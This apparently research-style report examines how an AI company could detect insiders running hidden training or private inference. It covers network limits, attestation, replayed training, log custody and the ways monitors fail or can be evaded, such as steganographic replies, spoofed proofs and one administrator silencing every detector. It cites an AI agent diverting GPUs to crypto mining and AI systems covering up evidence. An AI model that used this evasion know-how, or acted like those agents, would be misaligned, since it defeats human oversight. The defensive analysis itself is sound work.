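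Limits on connection speed don't depend on what the operator declares, but an inspector has to confirm that they are in place and that no hidden connection, such as a radio link, bypasses them. The exact limit is illustrative, because better training methods could make it too generous. It would also be inconvenient, since loading Llama through such a link would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening a faster connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

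An AI developer could not impose these limits on its training clusters, but it might use them on servers that only run released models. The secret 64-GPU job would fit inside a group of 128 GPUs and be unaffected, but with groups of eight, each 200 GB exchange would take more than 18 days. Copying the model out of a group would take just as long, so the limit would also hinder theft. The developer should enforce the limit on switches that the servers' administrators do not control, and open the faster connection only for an approved model update.

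### Heavy traffic with a legitimate purpose

The large gap between training and inference traffic depends on inference producing text. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that images, audio and video might not fit within the limit. If a video stream needs 5 megabits per second, a group serving 100 streams needs 500 megabits per second. At that speed, sending the compressed gradients in their example would take about 130 of the 620 seconds available.

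They suggest restricting some groups to text and overseeing the others more closely, or limiting only a group's outgoing traffic. But an AI agent that operates a computer may take in a constant stream of screen images, and an incoming link fast enough for those could also carry updated weights. In reinforcement learning, a small unmonitored cluster could then do the training while the monitored GPUs generated its data through what looks like ordinary inference. Scher and Thiergart make the related point that interconnect limits would do little to slow training if most of the computing went into generating data.

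This objection seems strong when the violator is a national government with hidden chips, but weaker when it is one employee, who would need a second cluster. An employer can also inspect its own traffic. A gateway could check that incoming images are really images and accept new weights only if they match an approved release. The gateway might still miss data hidden inside genuine images, which Cankaya and colleagues leave for future work.

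### Jobs that stay inside a server or rack

A lone employee may not need the network for training. On *SAKURAONE*, LoRA fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model took 28 minutes on one server with eight GPUs. The GPUs exchanged gradients over NVLink, so the network switches had no gradient traffic to record. Small jobs are also common. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, 95 per cent of jobs requested a single GPU.

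Switches miss most of the traffic even in some larger jobs. *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) models several ways of dividing a very large model and estimates that 80 to more than 95 per cent of the communication stays inside servers. Some newer NVIDIA racks connect 72 GPUs over NVLink, so the 64-GPU job could run entirely within one rack without sending gradients through the ordinary network. The GPUs' link counters would record the exchange, but a host administrator might falsify the readings.

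Storage records may still help, because a server has to load the model from somewhere. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 GB in a 16-bit format. If a server reads that much from the weights store and no job in the ledger explains it, the company should investigate. This signal fails if an earlier approved job left a copy on the server's own drives, which hold about 30 TB per server on *SAKURAONE*. The company can erase unreleased weights after each approved job and have someone outside the host team confirm the erasure. An off-chip power meter would catch jobs that still run from a local copy on servers that should be idle.

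### Results that leave by an approved route

Private use of a model is even harder to find in network records. A reply of 1,000 tokens is only about 2 KB, and an employee might read it through the same remote login they use for work. If they read it on the company's network, a tap at the data centre's boundary might record nothing unusual.

An insider might also hide information inside legitimate replies. An auditor can check a sample of replies by re-running the prompts, but the results may not match exactly because of small differences in GPU arithmetic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this variation could hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a dishonest operator who controlled every reply from 200,000 busy GPUs could send out a 1 TB model in under three days.

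An employee who controlled the replies from 64 GPUs would need about four years to send out a 200 GB model at the same rate per GPU, but little more than a second to send a 2 KB message. Making inference exactly reproducible would narrow this channel. To address ordinary private use, the company could route all replies through a gateway that records the user, the request and the approved model, and block other connections from servers that hold unreleased weights.

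## Signed proof of what software a machine is running

Attestation lets a company check which software a server loaded without trusting its administrators. It relies on a key inside the hardware that an administrator cannot read. A valid report identifies the software but not what anyone used it for, so the company still has to match each report to an approved job and test whether the machine did the declared work.

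### How a machine proves what it loaded

Attestation starts from a root of trust, a small piece of hardware that holds a secret key and runs fixed code when the machine boots. Before running the next program, this code measures it, which means computing a hash of the program's file. That program measures the one after it, and so on through the firmware, the hypervisor and the operating system.

On an ordinary server, a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) combines these measurements into a running value:

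new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can add to this value but can't reset it without restarting the machine, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own loading.

A separate checking server requests a report by sending a fresh random number to guard against old replies, as with usage readings. The security chip signs that number together with the running value, and the checking server compares the measurements with a list of approved software.

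Baker and colleagues point out that malicious firmware that measures itself could hide its own properties. They suggest that a government might have to open chips and scan the memory that holds the first firmware to run. An employer would normally trust the manufacturer, since an employee with host access is unlikely to have altered the chip's design.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects a job from the host's administrators. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never have, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. The processor also signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Someone with host access can still switch the virtual machine off, but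 should not be able to read or change its memory.

This could fill a gap in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, whose signed checks do not cover its monitoring program. If the company builds the monitoring program into the virtual machine's software image, the launch measurement covers it too. The GPU still wouldn't sign its usage readings, but the readings would reach the program over an encrypted link.

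NVIDIA's GPUs have their own attestation. Much of its design is secret, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 from public documents and intercepted messages:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture.
2. When the GPU starts, each stage of its firmware checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage before running it.
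3. The GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. A checking program in the confidential virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from that second key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
5. The GPU signs a report containing 64 measurements, and the checking program compares them with reference values from NVIDIA.

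The 64 measurements cover firmware and configuration. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a valid report from a Hopper GPU (the H100's generation) shows that NVIDIA made the chip and that it is running in confidential mode. The company also needs the virtual machine's report to learn which training program is using the GPU.

The hardware has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its NVLink traffic with other GPUs, while the newer B100 encrypts both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that workload attestation needed more research, mainly because confidential computing did not support jobs on several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (June 2026) described servers with NVIDIA's B300 in which one, two, four or eight GPUs can form a confidential group. Eight GPUs are enough for a small fine-tuning job,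 but a large training run would have to join many such groups.

An employee with host access could also use encryption to hide unapproved work, because monitoring software on the host cannot see inside a confidential virtual machine. The company should therefore treat any virtual machine as unapproved unless it has an attestation report that matches the job ledger.

Someone with physical access to a machine can defeat these protections. Monfared and colleagues cite a practical, low-cost break of NVIDIA's confidential computing, and note that its guarantees do not cover advanced physical and side-channel attacks. Gu and colleagues say the guarantees also exclude denial of service. Technicians who repair servers have physical access, so the company needs evidence besides attestation.

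### What a valid report proves

| Question | What a valid report shows |
|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine, with approved firmware? | Yes, provided the manufacturer's keys are secure |
| Which software did the machine load at launch? | The exact version of everything measured |
| What has the software done since? | Nothing |
| What are people using it for? | Nothing |
| How busy is the chip? | Nothing |
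| Where is the machine? | Nothing |
| What are machines that sent no report doing? | Nothing |

A signed report remains valid even if the approved program later loads more code or an attacker exploits a flaw in it. The company can reduce this risk by approving only software images that block unlisted code, but it cannot rule out undiscovered flaws.

Verifying what the software is used for is harder. PyTorch is a general training framework, so the same approved copy could fine-tune a model for a customer or make it secretly loyal to one person. In the earlier example of a fine-tuning job booked as model testing, fine-tuning and testing might use the same software image, in which case their launch measurements would be identical.

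### Binding reports to the job ledger

To distinguish these jobs, the company has to attest to the code and data as well as the framework. When it approves a job, it can record fingerprints (hashes) of the code, settings, starting weights and data in the ledger. A small launcher program in the confidential virtual machine would then compute the same fingerprints from the files it is about to load, and stop if they don't match. It would also add this value to the signed report:

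bound value = hash(random number, job identifier, code fingerprint, data fingerprint)

The signature shows only that some program in the virtual machine supplied the value. To rely on it, the company must also check that the launch measurement includes the approved launcher, and that the launcher blocks remote logins and unlisted code.

Researchers who edit their code many times a day would find this restrictive. For low-risk experiments, the launcher could record each new fingerprint without waiting for approval, so investigators could later see what ran. AI agents write code during the job, so nobody can fingerprint that code in advance. The company could run it in a separate virtual machine without GPUs, which would probably have stopped Alibaba's ROME agent from diverting GPUs to mining cryptocurrency.

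Baker and colleagues propose a more ambitious system for treaties. The operator would declare whether a job is training or inference and where in memory it will keep its weights and data. Trusted system software would check the declaration against the code and data as the job ran. They list this as an open research problem, partly because a program can disguise what it is doing.

### Missing reports and missing chips

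An employee running off-books work has no reason to send a report about it, so the company has to require a current report for every powered chip and use rack meters to find servers that draw power but send no report.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reveal deleted or withheld reports. A chip could track how many reports it has made with a counter that software can only increase. Each report could also state the GPU-hours it covers, so the company could compare their sum with the total. Or chips could limit their own functions until they receive confirmation that someone has collected their reports.

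More frequent requests are also more likely to reach a server while a secret job is running. Suppose the secret fine-tuning job occupies eight servers for six and a half hours, and the company sends each server one request a day at a random moment. Any one server has a 27 per cent chance of receiving its request during the job, and the chance that at least one of the eight does is about 92 per cent. With hourly requests, every server would receive at least six during the job.

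Even then, a server could restart with unapproved software and return to its normal software between two requests. Baker and colleagues suggest having trusted software record how long it has been running. An unexpectedly short time would reveal the restart, and the company could look for a matching repair ticket.

These checks work only if the company knows about every chip it owns. If someone records a working GPU as faulty, removes it from the inventory and installs it in a spare server, nobody will expect a report from it. Scher and Thiergart give the same reason for locating and counting chips before checking their use, so their treaty proposals begin with inspections, cameras and control of the chip supply chain.

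An employer can build its inventory from purchase invoices, delivery notes and disposal records. The inventory should list each GPU by its built-in identity, so that a replacement card appears as a new chip even if the server keeps its name. Someone outside the team that administers the servers should count the hardware periodically. Attestation can't replace this count because an attestation report doesn't show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

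Unlisted chips could also join an approved cluster and exchange data with it. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose that chips check one another's certificates before working together, or that each job's report list every chip in the cluster.

### Re-running samples of training

Attestation can show that a machine loaded the right program and data, but not that the declared training took place. The company can check that it did by repeating part of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data used between them. An auditor then repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and measures how close the resulting weights are to the saved ones.

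The original method tolerates small differences because GPUs round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an L40S GPU calculates a short sum of products as 0 and an A100 as 0.0020. Over many steps, such differences can produce noticeably different models.

A dishonest trainer can exploit this tolerance to "spoof" the proof. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes spoofing as producing a different training record that ends at the same model. *Proof-of-Learning* argued that this would take as much computation as honest training, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) introduced attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings of the check. It concluded that a provably robust version would require a better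 understanding of how deep learning works.

Several systems from 2026 remove the tolerance for small numerical differences or add other safeguards. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) hashes the settings, data and model state at each step and seals the record before the auditor chooses what to check. The auditor then restores a checkpoint and repeats the chosen steps with deterministic software, which performs calculations in a fixed order. If the GPUs and software match, an honest result should agree to the last bit. In tests of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps did.

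In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the weights in a signed chain at every training step, and replay about 1 per cent of the steps. They assume that a dishonest trainer controls the training program but not the machine it runs on. The practical version relies on a disguised signing program that the trainer supposedly cannot copy or modify. An employee with host access has more control than Liu and Sharma assume, so the company would do better to run the signing program in a confidential virtual machine or on a separate computer.

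In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went furthest by training a language model so that anyone can reproduce every step exactly, even on a different type of chip. They argue that checking only a sample of the steps can miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), because a few training examples may be enough to create one. They propose that many auditors divide up the steps and check the whole run.

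*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) returns to approximate matching but calibrates the tolerance on an honest run. It also notes that someone could defeat its protocol by recording segments of one training run and submitting a model from another. To prevent this, the auditor can check that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the final segment ends at the submitted model.

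| System | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Main limitation for an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReplayAudit* | 14 billion parameters | Training takes 13–50% longer at 7 billion parameters | Needs the same type of GPU and software |
| *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Not designed to resist host access |
| *OPEN-1B* | 1.6 billion | About 5–7 times slower than ordinary PyTorch | Too slow for most large runs |
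| *SciCheck* | 500,000 | Checking costs 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | Tested only on very small models |

An employer can use the same type of GPU for the original run and the re-run, so it doesn't need results to match exactly across different types of chip. *ReplayAudit* seems the closest fit. Almost all its extra training time comes from the deterministic calculations, which the employer could require only for jobs that use unreleased weights.

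Storage may be a larger problem. Xia and colleagues tested LoRA fine-tuning, which needs much smaller checkpoints than full fine-tuning. A full checkpoint of the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes 1.4 TB, so saving one every five steps of a 1,000-step job would take 280 TB. Saving one every 100 steps would take only 14 TB, but the auditor might then have to repeat up to 100 steps to check a single step.

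### How many steps to repeat

The formula for sampling network records also applies here, with a small correction because a run has a limited number of steps. For ten checks on a run of 200 steps, Xia and colleagues calculate that the chance of catching at least one false step is 5 per cent if the run contains one, 23 per cent if it contains five and 41 per cent if it contains ten.

One attempt to improve these odds concentrated the checks on steps with unusual reported losses or weight changes. This reduced the time needed to reach a given chance of selecting an altered step by 49 or 67 per cent when someone had altered the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment). It increased the time by 38 per cent when someone had skipped updates, because those steps did not look unusual. The person under suspicion may also be the one who reports the losses and weight changes, so the company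 should still choose some steps to check purely at random.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 checks give at least a 95 per cent chance of catching a run in which 10 per cent of the segments are fabricated. If only one segment was altered, their usual ten checks would catch it 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time. The auditor must keep the choice of segments secret until the whole run is on record, or the trainer will know which parts are safe to falsify.

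A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation is correct without repeating it or seeing its data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover gradients, the optimiser's state and random sampling. A company that can already inspect its employees' code and data has little need for a proof that hides the data.

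### Re-running inference

An auditor who re-runs a sample of a model's replies can often avoid the small mismatches described earlier. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software gave identical results when the hardware, software versions and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. The exceptions were some routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Recording the batch size adds only one number per calculation, and slower deterministic settings aren't needed.

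This could help expose a private prompt that an employee adds to an approved service, because the extra prompt changes the batch size, which can change the rounding in other users' results. But Cankaya found that batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, and that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results when it was generating text. The company would therefore also need the gateway's record of requests.

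### What re-running can miss

A successful re-run shows that the declared work gives the declared result, but not that the chip did nothing else. It helps find a hidden second program mainly by showing how much time the approved work needs and, as with the power bound, how much energy. If the employee books 417 GPU-hours for model testing and the company can repeat all the declared tests in 20, the other 397 GPU-hours need an explanation.

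An employee might try to make the declared work look larger than it was. Baker and colleagues warn about records that list the same work several times, include calculations the program never performed, or claim inference whose answers can be predicted with little compute. They recommend searching for duplicate jobs, comparing intermediate results as well as final answers, and checking the code for useless calculations, which they consider the hardest of these checks.

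Re-running also cannot show whether the declared work was acceptable. The guarantees from Xia and colleagues don't cover harmful training data that the trainer declared, because an honest replay would reproduce its effects exactly. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing samples of the data to a known source, comparing its statistics with those of the claimed type of data, and having an AI model inspect it. An employer can also ask a colleague who knows the project to read the code and a sample of the data before approving the job.

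## Whether the signals stay independent when one insider controls the hosts

Every signal described so far misses some off-books work, so a company would probably use several together. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this favours the defender, because someone hiding from monitors on the chip, in the cluster and at the building's supply has to evade all of them at once. That is true only if the monitors can fail separately. If one administrator can stop all three from reporting, the company has little more protection than one monitor would give it.

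### The argument and its premises

The case for catching an insider through reconciliation has four premises:

1. Hidden work disturbs several signals.
2. No single person can alter all of those signals.
3. The job ledger is truthful.
4. Somebody investigates the discrepancies.

If all four are true, off-books work leaves at least one genuine measurement that doesn't match the ledger, and somebody follows it up. Kimpson and colleagues made similar assumptions to derive their bound on hidden computation, namely that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work ran. An insider may be well placed to violate both assumptions.

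There is some physical reason to expect hidden work to disturb several signals. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same number of tokens. An employee can spread that computation out or do less of it, but cannot train a model without it.

A disturbance also has to be large enough to notice, which is much less likely inside a busy approved job than on a server that should be empty. The GPU's power reading, the rack meter and the building meter all measure electricity, so a hidden job that draws no unusual power will escape all three.

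### What each role could change

Whether one person can alter every signal depends on how the company divides access. The table is a judgement based on how clusters usually work. It assumes that people have only the access their role requires, and that readings go to a system none of them administers. "Alter" means changing a record, "suppress" means stopping it from arriving, and "explain" means giving a false, innocent reason for what it shows.

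| Role | Job ledger | Chip counters | Off-chip power and current sensors | Switch and storage records | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Explain, as maintenance | Alter, suppress | Explain, as testing | Explain, as testing | Suppress |
| Firmware or console administrator | Explain, as maintenance | Alter, suppress | Explain, as testing | Explain, as testing | Suppress; alter only by defeating the hardware's protections |
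| Scheduler database administrator | Alter, suppress | Explain | Explain | Explain | Explain |
| Network engineer | None | Suppress | Suppress | Alter, suppress | Suppress |
| Facilities engineer | None | None | Alter, suppress, explain | None | None |
| Executive who approves jobs | Alter, by approving a false description | Explain | Explain | Explain | Explain |

No role can alter every signal. If the insider is a host administrator, the company still has genuine readings from its meters, switches and storage servers. A network engineer can block many readings but falsify few of them, and missing readings are a reason to investigate.

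The scheduler database administrator and the executive cannot change the measurements, but either can make off-books use look approved in the ledger. The company compares every measurement with that same ledger, so adding another meter would not help against either of them.

Real jobs don't divide access as neatly as the table does. An engineer on night duty may have host, console and network access at once. If all the readings are stored in one database, its administrator can alter any of them, however many sensors there are. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe a similar weakness in the internet's 13 root name servers. Spreading the servers around the world protects them against fires and floods, but does little against someone who finds the same back door in all of them or uses one compromised server to corrupt the rest. A company should therefore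 check who has access to each reading at every point between the sensor and the investigator.

Finding one altered record should also lower the company's trust in others. When the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, assesses a deficient component, it raises the estimated chance that the same cause will disable the component's backups. A company that finds a falsified log could likewise suspect every record that the same account could have changed.

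### Why control matters more than the number of signals

Suppose a company has three detectors and investigates whenever any of them raises an alarm. Each misses 20 per cent of hidden jobs when nobody interferes. If the misses are independent, all three detectors miss the same job 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the person running the job controls all three and silences them:

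0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.107

The company now misses about 10.7 per cent of hidden jobs, roughly 13 times as many as before. The figures in this calculation and the table are illustrative.

| Number of detectors, each missing 20% | Chance that one person controls them all | Hidden jobs missed by every detector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 10% | 10.7% |
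| 10 | 10% | 10.0% |

Two detectors that no single person controls miss fewer hidden jobs than ten detectors with a 10 per cent chance that one person controls them all. More sensitive detectors would hardly help, because in the case with a 10.7 per cent miss rate, about 93 per cent of the missed jobs belong to someone who controls all three detectors. Waiting for a repeat offence would hardly help either, because if the same employee ran ten hidden jobs, there would still be a 10 per cent chance that the company detected none of them.

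Littlewood and Strigini give a general formula for two detectors, A and B:

chance that both miss = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates, and the covariance measures how much the detectors tend to miss the same attacks. With a 10 per cent chance of shared control, each detector's average miss rate rises from 20 to 28 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives 7.8 per cent, and the covariance adds 5.8 percentage points, so both detectors miss 13.6 per cent of hidden jobs. Littlewood and Strigini write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct", even for software that separate teams wrote to avoid shared faults.

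Detectors can miss the same jobs even without tampering. LoRA fine-tuning mixed with a lot of inference was the hardest disguise to detect, both for the classifier that used a current probe and for the one that used chip counters. If half of all hidden jobs were easy to detect and half were hard, and each detector missed 2 per cent of the easy ones and 38 per cent of the hard ones, each would still miss 20 per cent on average. But three detectors together would miss 2.7 per cent of jobs, instead of the 0.8 per cent expected if all jobs were equally hard to detect. An employee who knew which jobs were hard to detect could run only those, and all three detectors would then miss 5.5 per cent of them.

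Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each detector separately against every type of attack, then choosing detectors with different weaknesses. The two detectors that perform best individually may not make the best pair. For example, a company that already has an electrical current probe might gain more by recording which model weights each server reads than by adding a second classifier to detect training.

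People can also combine their access. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database. This figure covers only known crimes and doesn't measure the chance that a cheat controls every detector, but it suggests that a company should also plan for insiders working together. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, the median loss from frauds by three or more people was almost six times that from frauds by one person. Groups may be better at getting round controls, though large frauds may also need more people.

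Two people who share access can still collude, and one of them may be coerced. Bunn and Sagan describe a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault could be opened only by two managers together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families and forced the two men to help. AI developers acknowledge that they cannot yet stop the most capable insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a February 2026 Anthropic report that places sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's security standards.

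### Whether the ledger is truthful

A compute ledger can record hours accurately but misstate what they were used for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects leading AI companies to track their compute meticulously, because they need the figures for budgets and planning, but says it is hard to sort that compute by use. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish checking that declared work is what the operator says it is from checking that no undeclared work took place.

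Some evidence does not depend on the ledger. Scher and Thiergart distinguish affirmative claims, that a chip was doing a particular permitted task, from negative claims, that it could not have been part of a large training run because its network links were too slow. A false job description undermines only the affirmative claims.

On training clusters, which need fast links, the company can instead compare the ledger with documents that the person who approved the job did not write, such as the project's budget request and its results. If an employee booked 417 GPU-hours for model testing, somebody should have received test scores. This check matters most when the approver is senior. In ACFE's cases, the median loss from frauds by owners and executives was more than nine times that from frauds by employees, perhaps partly because fewer people could question what an owner or executive authorised.

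### Whether anyone investigates

Organisations often fail to act on warnings they already have. In a study cited by Bunn and Sagan, 97 per cent of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure had worried supervisors or colleagues beforehand, and their organisations had ignored the signs. Such signs are easier to recognise afterwards, and the study does not show how many harmless employees behaved the same way.

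Each team can also assume that another is responsible. Before a US Army officer killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force each believed that the other was monitoring his communications. In an AI company, the facilities team might notice extra power use and assume that the computing team knows the reason.

Every detector is less useful when the company fails to investigate flagged jobs. In the illustrative case above, the three detectors flag 89.3 per cent of hidden jobs. If the company properly investigates only 80 per cent of those, it catches 71 per cent of all hidden jobs.

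A company can test this premise with a drill. An authorised person runs a harmless job that isn't in the ledger, without warning the investigators, and the company sees whether anyone asks about it. Kimpson recommends testing the detector with known training runs, and a drill would also test the investigators.

Colleagues can also provide evidence that someone with host access cannot edit. Baker et al. include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six "largely independent" layers of verification, and ACFE found that 55 per cent of fraud tips came from employees. But a short job that one person runs at night may have no witnesses.

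### Four cases

The next table gives a judgement of how strongly each signal would reveal four kinds of misuse, assuming nobody has falsified it. Private inference has two columns because an employee might run a separate copy of the model or send private prompts to a shared copy. Nobody has tested these combinations against a real insider.

| Signal | Small fine-tune on servers marked as under maintenance | Large unlisted training run | Different model trained inside an approved job | Private inference on a separate copy | Private inference on a shared copy |
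|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack power | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Strong | None |
| Building power | None | Strong | None | None | None |
| Current signature | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Moderate | None |
| Chip counters | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Strong | None |
| Switch records | Strong across several servers; none within one | Strong | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Storage records | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | None |
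| Attestation | Moderate | Strong | Strong, if it covers the code, data and starting weights | Moderate | None |
| Re-running the approved work | None | None | Strong | None | Weak |
| Log of requests to the model | None | None | None | None | Strong |

Suppose the secret 64-GPU fine-tune from the earlier example runs on eight servers that the ledger lists as under repair. The rack meters would show that the servers were busy, but a legitimate test could look the same, since technicians may run repaired machines at full load for hours. Repeated 200 GB exchanges between the servers would be more suspicious, as would a read of unreleased weights from storage. Even so, a technician might have used a real training program to test the repaired machines. A repair ticket opened by somebody else, test results, and the absence of any new saved model would each support that explanation.

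If 2,000 H100s that should be idle are running an unlisted training job, they add about 1.3 megawatts to the building's draw, far more than the 0.07-megawatt error of a 0.5 per cent meter. The run would also produce heavy network traffic and many checkpoints, and colleagues would notice the missing chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that the main training stage of a large model takes months of planning and dedicated hardware reservations, so a run without either would be unusual. The most likely innocent explanations are a ledger fault, an approved run that restarted under a new job number, or a confidential project whose entry investigators are not allowed to see. Someone outside the project should be able to confirm that a confidential entry exists and covers those chips.

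If an employee has approval to train one model and trains another, the hours match the approved job and the power may match too. Network traffic would help if the models differed in size. A model with 70 billion weights exchanges about 140 GB of gradients per step, compared with about 200 GB for one with 100 billion. If the sizes are the same, the company needs to check attested fingerprints of the job's files, or re-run the approved job to see whether it reproduces the saved weights.

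An innocent researcher may have changed the design after approval and forgotten to update the ledger, or loaded the wrong checkpoint. Earlier versions of the code and messages to colleagues would usually show this. Junior staff may also be able to change an approved job. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a Chinese news report, relayed by Reuters, that an intern sabotaged model training by altering code, though it notes that little is known about the incident.

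**Private inference on an unreleased model.** Memory use and power draw would reveal a separate copy on a supposedly empty server, but an engineer may have forgotten to shut it down after an approved test, in which case its start time should match the test. Private prompts to a shared copy look like approved work, so only a log of requests would reveal them reliably. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report whether they log all interactions with internal models and whether they search those logs for unusual use. An odd prompt may still be part of someone's job, such as testing whether the model will help with a cyberattack.

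These judgements need to be read with the table of roles. Littlewood and Strigini show that two detectors together miss no more attacks of any one type than the better of the two does alone, even if their failures are closely linked. For each form of misuse, the company can therefore cross out the signals that a given role could falsify and see whether a strong one remains. If a host administrator runs a fine-tune across several servers, the switch records remain. Detecting private prompts to a shared copy depends entirely on the request log, so the log's administrator could hide them without help.

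### From an unexplained reading to an accusation

A residual can support only a finding of undeclared activity, meaning that a machine did something the ledger does not account for. To establish this, investigators need a reading the suspect could not have altered and a copy of the ledger as it stood at the time. They also have to rule out late entries, faulty sensors, mismatched clocks and ordinary maintenance. Before questioning a suspect who has host access, they should copy any records that person could change.

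To establish that undeclared AI training took place, investigators need evidence of what the machine computed. Other loads can produce the power rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues detect, so that rhythm is not enough by itself. Gradient-sized exchanges between servers make training a more likely explanation. The best evidence would be a saved model that matches no approved one, together with the code and data that produced it. If investigators can repeat some of the training steps and get the same weights, few other explanations remain. Without a saved model, they may be unable to tell a successful training run from a test that discarded its results. For private inference, the equivalent evidence is a record of the prompts and replies.

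Neither finding shows who started the job, even if ten sensors all indicate that 64 GPUs trained a model. To accuse a named person of intentional misuse, the company has to link the account to that person through records kept outside the servers, such as remote-access logs, because a host administrator may be able to use a colleague's account. It also needs evidence that the person knew the rule, had no permission and did not make an honest mistake. A stolen password, a faulty script or an AI agent, as in the Alibaba case, could also explain the job.

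Intent can remain uncertain even after the other facts are settled, as with the researcher who mined bitcoin on two university supercomputers. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers' risk reports include violations of security rules whether or not anyone has established malicious intent. A company that follows this practice can record an unlisted job, stop it and correct the ledger without first proving that somebody meant harm.

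## Who should hold the records

Investigators need records that a suspect could not have changed, so a company has to decide who keeps them before anything goes wrong. No one who can run hidden work should be able to change the readings or ledger entries that would reveal it, hold records back until related evidence has expired, or rule that a discrepancy is harmless. A host administrator could do the last of these if the company let them class their own fine-tuning job as maintenance.

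### Separating the duties

Accountants guard against fraud through separation of duties, so no one person can authorise a transaction, carry it out, record it and check the record. In a cluster, the equivalent duties are approving jobs, administering the servers, keeping the ledger and measurements, and investigating the residual. The infrastructure team will still have to explain many discrepancies, because it knows which servers it was repairing, but somebody else should decide whether to accept the explanation and close the case.

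This division is harder to maintain in an emergency. An engineer fixing a fault at night may need rights that nobody should hold permanently. The company can grant those rights for a few hours and record the grant in a log that the engineer can't edit.

AI agents that maintain servers need the same restrictions as human administrators. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat their observability tools (the software that records what machines do) as security-critical infrastructure. If copies of one AI model both run the servers and review the logs, the company hasn't really separated those duties.

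### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An append-only log accepts new records but does not allow changes to old ones. Access permissions can enforce this, but an administrator can override them. To make any change detectable, the company can chain the records with hashes, as a server's security chip does with its software measurements. Changing an old record then changes its hash and every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest hash to a second party at regular intervals. A recalculated log would not match the hashes that the second party already holds.

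A year of hourly hashes, at 32 bytes each, takes up about 280 kilobytes. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the records, provided each record includes a secret random number so that nobody can test guesses about its contents.

The company should protect the job ledger in the same way. Suppose an employee starts a secret job at 1 a.m. and adds a false maintenance entry for it at 9 a.m. The hashes sent out overnight would show that the entry did not exist when the job began. The employee might still claim to have forgotten to log the job, but could not backdate the entry.

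This kind of log also preserves any false reading that someone entered. It can't show that a record never arrived unless the company numbers the records and expects them on a schedule. If somebody destroys the log, the hashes prove only that it once existed.

The second party can store an encrypted copy of the records themselves in case the originals are destroyed. The company could split the key between its board's audit committee and an outside auditor, so that neither could read the copy alone. Ordinary readings would need little storage. If each of 10,000 GPUs produced ten eight-byte readings a minute, a year's data would take up about 420 GB before compression. The company should keep the records for longer than a scheme might go undetected, which was about nine months in the Sarov mining case.

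### Comparing the custodians

The table compares eight possible custodians at a typical AI developer. The ratings are a judgement, and a company's own structure could change them.

| Custodian | What it already sees | Independence | Technical competence | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure team | Almost everything, including counters and repairs | None, because its members have host access | High | It would be checking its own members |
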